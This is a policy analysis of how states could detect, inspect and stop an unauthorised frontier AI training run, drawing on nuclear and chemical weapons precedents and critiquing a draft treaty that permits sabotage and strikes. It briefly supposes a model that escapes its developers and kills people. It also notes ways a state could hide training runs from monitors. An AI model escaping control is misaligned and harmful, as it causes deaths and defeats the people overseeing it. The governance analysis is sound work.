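The small state is especially vulnerable to a chip ban. If it has only 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years instead of 116 days. But the ban has to take effect before the chips are delivered. Once the state has a complete cluster, cutting off supply stops it from expanding and may make repairs harder, but the training run can continue.

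Pressure can also fail against a small state that values its project enough. North Korea built nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. It could develop much of what it needed at home, but a small host could hardly make 100,000 advanced chips itself. A friendly great power could still supply the chips, and version A would then begin to resemble version B.

In version B, members also have to consider their own losses. Cutting trade with a small state costs most of them very little, but a permanent member may buy a large share of their exports or supply their cloud services. It can also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the minimum tax and the shipping framework. If members expect to lose more from a trade war than they gain from the ban, some will leave the coalition, and each departure reduces the pressure on the host.

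Arresting individuals raises the same difficulty. In December 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians, whom it released in September 2021 when Meng was allowed to go home. A government considering whether to arrest engineers from a permanent member's AI project would have reason to fear that its own citizens might be detained too.

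In version B, the host's economy protects it from market pressure more than its veto does. Britain and France are permanent members too, but they depend heavily on foreign chips and trade, so a broad coalition might well sway either of them. The United States controls much of the supply that a ban would rely on, and China is building its own chip industry. Trade measures might delay a training run in either country or make it more expensive, but they are unlikely to stop one that the government considers vital.

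Even a small state that gives in may not stop for good. It could join the agreement, regain its chip supply and continue the training run in a building that no outsider has seen. The members would want to inspect the building before lifting the ban, but the state might refuse inspection while accepting every other condition.

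## Inspecting states that do not want to be inspected

An agency that wants to inspect a data centre needs either the host state's consent, given for that visit or in an earlier treaty, or an order from the Security Council. Even with an order, someone in the host state has to let the inspectors in, because they are unarmed.

### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all its members except five recognised nuclear powers to accept these checks, called safeguards. The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Every other treaty member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and install seals and cameras.

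Routine inspections reach only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, calls this a serious weakness and traces it to states' fears of industrial espionage when they negotiated the rules in 1969–71. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections of its declared facilities had almost completely missed the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

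The IAEA already had a stronger power, the special inspection. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency can ask to visit places the state never declared. Inspectors need the state's agreement to enter, but if the agency's 35-member Board of Governors declares access essential and urgent, the state is obliged to grant it. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council. The state's general consent therefore creates the duty to give access, but in practice inspectors cannot get in unless the state also agrees to the specific visit. The agency has demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state only once, in North Korea.

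After the failure in Iraq, IAEA members agreed on a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places, often on 24 hours' notice. Because these visits are a normal part of the system, asking for one is less accusatory than demanding a special inspection. But the Protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

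### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors stronger powers on paper. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member must permit it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, needs to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country.

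The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Permanent members of the Security Council have no veto and must accept challenge inspections like every other party to the treaty.

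The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or proposing another way to show that it has complied. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. A government could remove papers or computer drives in that time, but not a factory.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state has requested a challenge inspection since 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention in its early years but never requested an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources and risks a request against itself in return. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) suggests that governments did not request an inspection in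 Syria because they feared the political risks and worried that a botched inspection would damage the procedure itself.

Because the procedure has gone unused, some members have also not fully prepared for it. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated an airport or other entry point for inspectors, as the treaty requires. The procedure might still deter some cheating, but a government could reasonably doubt that anyone would use it. An AI agency might do better with frequent visits to sites chosen at random, which would let it inspect a suspicious data centre without accusing anyone.

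### Watching without permission

Satellites can pass over any country without its consent, whereas foreign aircraft need permission to enter its airspace. In the START treaties, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia agreed not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Remote observation has limits. In 1963 seismic stations could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have needed on-site inspections of suspicious events. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert, because each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept. The two governments could not agree,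 and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

Insiders can reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which breached a convention that has no inspectors. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work. Engineers might report a forbidden training run, especially if other countries offered them protection. But informants can lie, and a government that wants a particular answer may believe them too easily.

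### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The most intrusive inspections of a sovereign state began after Iraq lost the war over Kuwait. In April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII, ordering Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq accepted in writing three days later, but its army was beaten and its oil exports were under embargo, so it consented under pressure at best.

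The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to work alongside the IAEA. Iraq obstructed both. In September 1991 its soldiers held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents they had found about the nuclear programme. Until 1995, Iraq also denied having made biological weapons.

The inspections nevertheless worked. By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, many of them empty. The IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. These results depended on Iraq having just lost a war to a coalition backed by the Security Council, a situation few target states are in.

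UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspections did not resume for almost four years. Reports soon followed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. These reports damaged the claim that the inspectors served only the United Nations and gave later governments a reason to distrust inspection teams.

During the gap in inspections, American and British intelligence agencies had to rely more on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and exiles. They knew that Iraq had lied before and could not account for all its old weapons, and by 2002 they had concluded that it still had some. In fact, Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it. Because it had done this without the required supervision, it could not prove that it had disarmed.

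Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy them. They found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, but said they could not rule out everything. In March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, asked for more time, which he described as "not years, nor weeks, but months". The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. US government investigators concluded in 2004 that the stockpiles did not exist.

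The inspectors had been closer to the truth than foreign governments, and more cautious about what they did not know. An unexplained gap in the records may mean that a government is hiding something, but it may also mean that a frightened or disorganised government threw the records away.

### North Korea

North Korea showed how a state can defeat an inspection by leaving the treaty. In 1992 IAEA samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites where nuclear waste might show how much it had produced, and in February 1993 the IAEA's Board called access to them essential and urgent. North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

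North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it took effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency had detected a serious problem thirteen years before the test, but this did not give anyone the power to inspect without North Korea's consent.

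The Council imposed sanctions after that test and strengthened them repeatedly over the next eleven years. From 2009 a panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded them. In March 2024 thirteen Council members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia's veto ended it. The sanctions have no end date, so they continue without the body that reported who was breaking them. Eleven countries have since set up a monitoring team, but it lacks the panel's UN mandate.

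An AI agreement would be safer if the monitors' mandate lasted as long as the rules they monitor. Otherwise, a veto could remove the inspectors and leave the limits formally in force but unmonitored.

### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons, and the Security Council made the plan binding. Trapp calls this "coercive compliance".

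Syria might have argued that its accession was void because it was made under the threat of air strikes, but it never pressed the point. Once a government has admitted inspectors and the Council has ordered it to cooperate, renouncing its accession would achieve little.

A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN eliminated Syria's declared chemical weapons stockpile in about a year, a large success in the middle of a civil war. But the mission could remove only what it knew about, and reports of new chemical attacks emerged in 2014.

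The OPCW's Executive Council had given its staff an extraordinary mandate to inspect any site in Syria that a member named, unless the OPCW's head considered the visit unwarranted or the members settled the matter by consultation. No member requested such an inspection. The OPCW instead investigated through missions agreed with the Syrian government, so their scope depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty the organisation had imposed. Al-Bab (2021) reports that they hoped this would make Syria cooperate, but it had the opposite effect.

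Much of the missing information became known only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors back in. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) said that 19 of the 26 problems with Syria's declarations remained open. More than 100 places might have been involved in the weapons programme.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and OPCW staff asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had taken them away a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

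In May the OPCW disclosed a cache of previously undeclared weapons in Syria, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. Pressure eliminated Syria's declared arsenal in a year, but inspectors reached these bombs only after a change of government more than a decade later.

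### Iran

After the 2002 exposure, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. It applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016 until February 2021, when its parliament ordered a halt after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

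The Council's resolution endorsing the deal included a procedure known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no permanent member could protect Iran by itself. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

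Snapback solves part of the veto problem, but the permanent members must agree to it beforehand, and it cannot make them enforce the sanctions it restores. Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions on Iran as legally invalid, which gave Iran a good chance of finding trading partners who would ignore them.

The sanctions did not restore access either. Inspectors have not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Before the attack, the agency had estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms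 of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

The IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

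The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). He has the better legal argument, since a state cannot normally suspend its safeguards because it feels threatened. But Iran's practical worry has some basis, because a good inspection report describes where things are, and a hostile air force could use it. A list of a country's large data centres would carry the same risk, so an AI agency would have to guard its files from its own member states.

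### What outsiders can see of an AI project

A training run is easier to detect than sarin in one respect, because it needs a lot of chips and electricity. If each of the host's 100,000 chips uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can observe the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. Chip makers in member states can report how many chips they sold to the host, but they can't always trace smuggled chips.

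Small sites are harder to spot. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw only 14 megawatts and look much like any other data centre. Ten of these could match a single cluster of 100,000 chips if the developer linked them efficiently. That is difficult, but it might be worth the effort for a government that wanted to hide its work.

Little of what happens inside a data center is visible. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Photographs don't show the algorithms, and a better algorithm may produce an equally dangerous model with less computation. Even a finished model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nuclear inspectors can find uranium particles on a wall years after the work stopped, but a copied or deleted model leaves little evidence outside the computers' own records.

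Records are the most valuable thing a host state could provide. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would both declare large training runs. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and chips might use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without revealing the training method. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

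Daley warns that the parts of such a system can work against each other. Better analysis of the records would catch more cheating, but it would also reveal more of each side's secrets to its rival, which gives both a reason to hand over less. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent might see no benefit in joining. These difficulties apply to states that want some agreement, whereas the host in the test case has not promised anyone its records.

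### From the inspector's notebook to a decision

Governments, rather than inspectors, normally decide what happens to a state that cheats. IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board. The Board can then refer the matter to the Security Council. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the rest. The OPCW's staff report to its Executive Council, which can also bring a case to the Security Council or the UN General Assembly.

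This separation keeps technical staff out of political disputes, but it also lets governments ignore what the staff suspect. In March 2026 the OPCW's head said the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. An AI agency should probably be able to open an inquiry without waiting for a government to complain, since a government with commercial ties to the host may prefer not to.

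The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the final report of a challenge inspection to be sent promptly to all members. If an AI agency followed this rule, a permanent member in version B could veto any penalty but could not stop other governments from reading the evidence, except for details too dangerous to share.

In version A, the Security Council could order the small state to admit inspectors, or members could require access before ending a chip ban. Neither method guarantees that the state will be honest, as Syria showed. In version B, the realistic offer is mutual inspection. The nuclear arms treaty New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. But Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022, which shows that a great power can withdraw consent when relations worsen.

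### How much a suspicion proves

Members would usually have to act on incomplete evidence. Suppose they watch 1,000 suspect data centres, 20 of which are breaking the compute limit. Their method flags 90 percent of the sites in breach but also 5 percent of the compliant ones. It therefore flags 18 sites in breach and 49 compliant ones, so only about 27 percent of the flagged sites are breaking the limit.

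Even a method that catches nine breaches in ten can produce a lot of false alarms, because there are 49 times as many innocent sites as guilty ones and a small error rate is enough to flag many of them. A flag would be right about 82 percent of the time if 20 percent of the sites were in breach, but less than 4 percent of the time if only 0.2 percent were.

Governments rarely know that starting figure, so they estimate it from what they already believe about a country. Iraq's past lies were a good reason to suspect it in 2002, but they also led analysts to treat weak evidence as strong.

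A host's refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of guilt. Suppose that 80 percent of guilty hosts refuse a visit, and that 20 percent of innocent hosts also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by four. A second method of observation might help more than a refusal does, if it is as accurate as the first method and its mistakes are independent.

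| Evidence (invented numbers) | Guilty sites, on average | Innocent sites, on average | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond being on the list | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One method flags the site | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| One method flags it and the host refuses a visit | 14.4 | 9.8 | 60% |
| Two independent methods flag it | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |

Checking that two reports are independent is harder than assuming it. If two agencies rely on the same informant, or misread the same satellite picture, the second report adds almost no evidence and the chance stays near 27 percent. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, the claim that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, who later admitted lying.

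A 27 percent chance is still high if the site might be training a catastrophically dangerous system. It easily justifies asking the host for an explanation, requesting an urgent visit and perhaps delaying the next shipment of chips for a few weeks. These steps do fairly little harm to an innocent host, and a visit could clear it. A long trade ban needs better evidence, because bans based on a 27 percent chance would punish many innocent countries.

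Destroying a data centre on the basis of a single flag would be far worse, because no later inspection could undo it. If members attacked all 67 flagged sites, they would hit 49 sites that were within the limit and still miss two of the 20 that were breaking it.

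## Armed force and sabotage against a state that refuses

If the host keeps inspectors out and continues its training run, other states may consider stopping the run by force. The UN Charter allows force against another state on two grounds: self-defence and Security Council authorisation. Only the Council could provide a clear legal ground for force against a training run that has harmed nobody.

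### What the Charter allows

The Council's permission to use force can outlast the crisis it was meant for. In November 1990 the Council let states use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it set no end date. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they argued that Iraq's later breaches had revived that permission. Four months earlier, however, the American ambassador had assured the Council that its newest resolution on Iraq contained no "hidden triggers", and many governments rejected the argument. A resolution authorising force against a data centre should therefore name its target and expire soon.

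Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must report its actions to the Security Council, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that even arming rebels in another country is not one. By that standard, training a model falls well short of an armed attack.

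But if the host's government used the finished model to shut down hospitals abroad and patients died, the victims' state could plausibly claim self-defence. The claim would be weaker if the model escaped and caused the same deaths without the government's knowledge, because states disagree about whether one state may use force on another's territory against an attacker that the government there does not control.

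### Acting before an attack

In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, which was carrying men and supplies to Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers still use this formula to decide when a state may strike first against an imminent attack. Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think the state has to wait until the attack begins.

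Preventive force, meaning force against a danger that might arise later, is much less widely accepted. In 2004, a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that states should take such dangers to the Security Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

The training run fits Webster's formula badly. It takes about 116 days, which leaves plenty of time to deliberate, and the imminent event is the completion of a model, not an attack. Supporters of early action would answer that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to prevent the harm arrives. If nobody could stop a superintelligent system once it existed, that chance would come before any attack began. This is a serious argument, but a nervous government could announce years too early that its last chance had arrived, and nobody could prove it wrong.

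### Necessity

A state can sometimes plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows the plea only if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and a state that helped cause the emergency cannot use the plea.

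The rule suits cases like that of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and spilled oil that drifted towards Cornwall. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no government protested.

Human survival is surely an essential interest. The International Court of Justice accepted in a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. But the International Law Commission's commentary requires clear evidence of the peril, though it allows some uncertainty, and the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether the evidence is sufficient. The plea also fails if other lawful means were available, even more expensive ones, so a government that had never tried to cut off the host's chip supply would probably lose.

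Even a government that met all these conditions could not use necessity to excuse an air strike. Article 26 rules out that excuse for breaches of peremptory norms, and the ban on aggression is one. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombing another state's territory as an example. The Commission adds that Article 25 was not meant to cover the rules on force between states. It recalls a notorious abuse from 1914, when Germany's chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law in defending the occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg.

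The legal case against sabotage is weaker when it causes no physical damage. A cyber operation that secretly corrupted the training run might breach the host state's sovereignty without amounting to a use of force. Necessity could then excuse it in principle, though the saboteur might still owe compensation.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that did not yet contain fuel. Israel called this self-defence, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the Security Council adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it.

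The Council noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards and that, according to the IAEA, they had worked satisfactorily. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, since a state that admits inspectors expects some protection in return. It also affirmed every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and a state accused of hosting a dangerous AI training run would cite that right.

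The raid therefore broke the law, and the Council's response strengthened the rule against preventive strikes. But the Council imposed no sanctions, so the state that broke the rule faced little penalty.

Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded the secret nuclear programme that inspectors found after the 1991 war. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one. An attack on a data centre could likewise make a state more determined to develop AI, and the replacement data centre might be harder to find.

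A second Israeli raid, in September 2007, had a clearer result. It destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, and Syria did not rebuild it. Few governments protested, but Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, so they had no public legal justification to accept or reject.

### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 Serbian forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without authorisation from the Security Council, where Russia and China would have used their vetoes. Two days into the campaign, Russia asked the Council to condemn it, but only Russia, China and Namibia voted in favour. The other twelve members voted against.

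An independent commission co-chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2011) also treats legality and legitimacy as separate questions.

NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo did not create a right of humanitarian intervention. Britain claimed that a state may use force in exceptional circumstances to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but most of its allies avoided claiming a general right. The Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected any such right. The campaign largely achieved its aim, since Yugoslav forces withdrew in June and most refugees returned. But those forces had expelled Kosovo Albanians at a faster rate after the bombing began, and NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians.

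A government that attacked a data centre would probably hope for the same verdict. In Kosovo, however, people could see refugees crossing the border, while the harm from an unfinished AI model would still be hypothetical. If the attack succeeded, that harm would never be observed, and critics could always say that the model would not have caused any.

### The responsibility to protect and Libya

At the UN's World Summit in 2005, governments accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act "through the Security Council" and "on a case-by-case basis" if a state manifestly failed to do so and peaceful means were inadequate. This gave moral support to intervention but left the Council's legal control of force unchanged. The list does not include reckless AI training runs, and a General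 Assembly debate in 2009 confirmed that most governments wanted to keep it short.

In March 2011 the Council applied the idea to Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's troops were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi. Resolution 1973 authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

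NATO's air strikes stopped the advance, then continued for seven months until rebels killed Gaddafi. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Russia and China in complaining that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a campaign to change the government. NATO governments replied that civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi could attack them. The intervention was lawful at first, but its later stages are much harder to fit within the mandate. It probably saved lives in Benghazi, but Libya then fell into years of civil war.

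The intervention in Libya made the next authorisation harder to obtain. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, Russia cited NATO's actions in Libya. North Korea drew the lesson that disarming leaves a state open to attack, because Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A state considering whether to shut down an AI project will want assurance that it will not be attacked afterwards.

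### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. Nine days later the United States attacked three of the sites, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Israel said Iran was close to having nuclear weapons, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The IAEA's head said during the bombing that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

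Governments were more divided over the strikes than they had been in 1981. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while China, Russia and many Muslim-majority states condemned the strikes. The Council adopted no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed any that criticised it. The strikes probably broke the law as most states understand it, but the divided response has weakened the rule against preventive force.

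The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a much larger war, so they evidently did not think the first strikes had solved the problem.

American officials justified the new attack as protecting American forces and Israel, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, answered that future risks alone do not justify self-defence. Hindustan Times' *Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel* (2026) reports his warning that placing power above law endangers the world's legal order. Araghchi represents the attacked government, but Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, reached a similar conclusion. His *An Unserious Justification for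 an Unnecessary War* argues that the American letter to the Council gives no legal basis for the attack.

The fighting has been hard to end. In June, Iran said that fresh American strikes had made a ceasefire "meaningless", according to PressTV's *‘Criminal’ US strikes clear breach of international law, makes ceasefire ‘meaningless’* (2026). By August, Iran was setting conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil (Schmitt, *Iran’s Conditions for Reopening Hormuz and International Law*, 2026). In November, Schmitt judged in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States was losing the war despite having won nearly every military engagement.

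Bombing destroyed equipment in Iran, but it also left outsiders much less able to see what remained. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA made the referral in October over the access Iran still refused. Destroying an AI project's equipment but losing sight of what remained would be a poor trade, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

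### A draft treaty that permits attacks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on AI training and research, with enforcement under Article XII. That article lets any party take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. The target may be a party or a non-party. The main conditions are:

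- The acting state must have "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement.
- The action must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Except in emergencies, other steps come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must not be a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or seizing resources.
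- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, at once or as soon as security permits.
- The agreement's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues defend stating all this openly. They argue that governments would know what to expect, and that written conditions might prevent abuse that an unwritten threat would not. Both points are reasonable, and few treaties set out their own enforcement so frankly.

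The conditions are looser than they first appear, however. "Imminently" refers to the start of AI development, not to an attack, so a state could strike before the forbidden work had begun. The duty to limit harm to civilians applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", while the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires. The draft also requires the Executive Council's unanimous approval for a challenge inspection, but no approval for a military strike.

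Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft attacked Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors.

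Only the sanctions rested on a clear decision of the Security Council. Russia and China condemned the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged Stuxnet, so it is poor evidence of a legal right to sabotage. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, which is not in dispute. The list leaves out Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the preventive strike that the Council most clearly condemned.

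### What members can waive and what they cannot impose

Parties to the draft promise not to answer a proper Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat it as aggression. They can largely make that promise to each other, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it has no effect on a host state that never joined. That state keeps its protection against the use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. If other states bombed its data centre, it could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies to help.

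Article 103 of the Charter also puts Charter duties above the draft agreement. A party could not use Article XII as a defence to a complaint under Article 2(4). If the Security Council ordered sanctions against the attacker, the parties would have to impose them despite their promise.

A larger difficulty is that Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm. Under Article 44, the parties to such a treaty cannot remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If Article XII authorised aggression, the whole agreement could be void, including its limits on training. A court would probably try to avoid this by noting that Article XII invokes self-defence and reading it to permit only what Article 51 of the UN Charter already allows. The agreement would then survive, but Article XII would not create any new right to attack.

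It is less certain whether parties can agree in advance to attacks on themselves. A state can validly invite foreign troops onto its territory. The African Union's founding treaty goes further and lets the organisation intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the objection that states cannot consent to force against themselves, but reply that a democratic people could authorise force against anyone who overthrew its government. Their reply does not cover AI, where the target would be the government's own project.

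| Action under the draft | Against a party | Against the host, a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and visa bans | Parties can agree to accept them | Often lawful, subject to trade treaties |
| Cyber sabotage of a training run | Advance consent would probably cover it | Probably unlawful, though necessity might excuse a minor case |
| Bombing a data centre | Disputed, even with advance consent | Unlawful without Council authorisation or an armed attack |

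Cyprus shows how such consent can go wrong. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if joint action proved impossible, with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and its troops are still there. The MIRI draft has a better safeguard than the Cyprus treaty because it prohibits permanent occupation, but someone would still have to enforce that prohibition.

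Under the draft, a state that withdraws would also remain subject to Protective Actions. It would then be a non-party again, and its earlier consent would hardly justify bombing it. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those sanctions bound North Korea because it was still a UN member.

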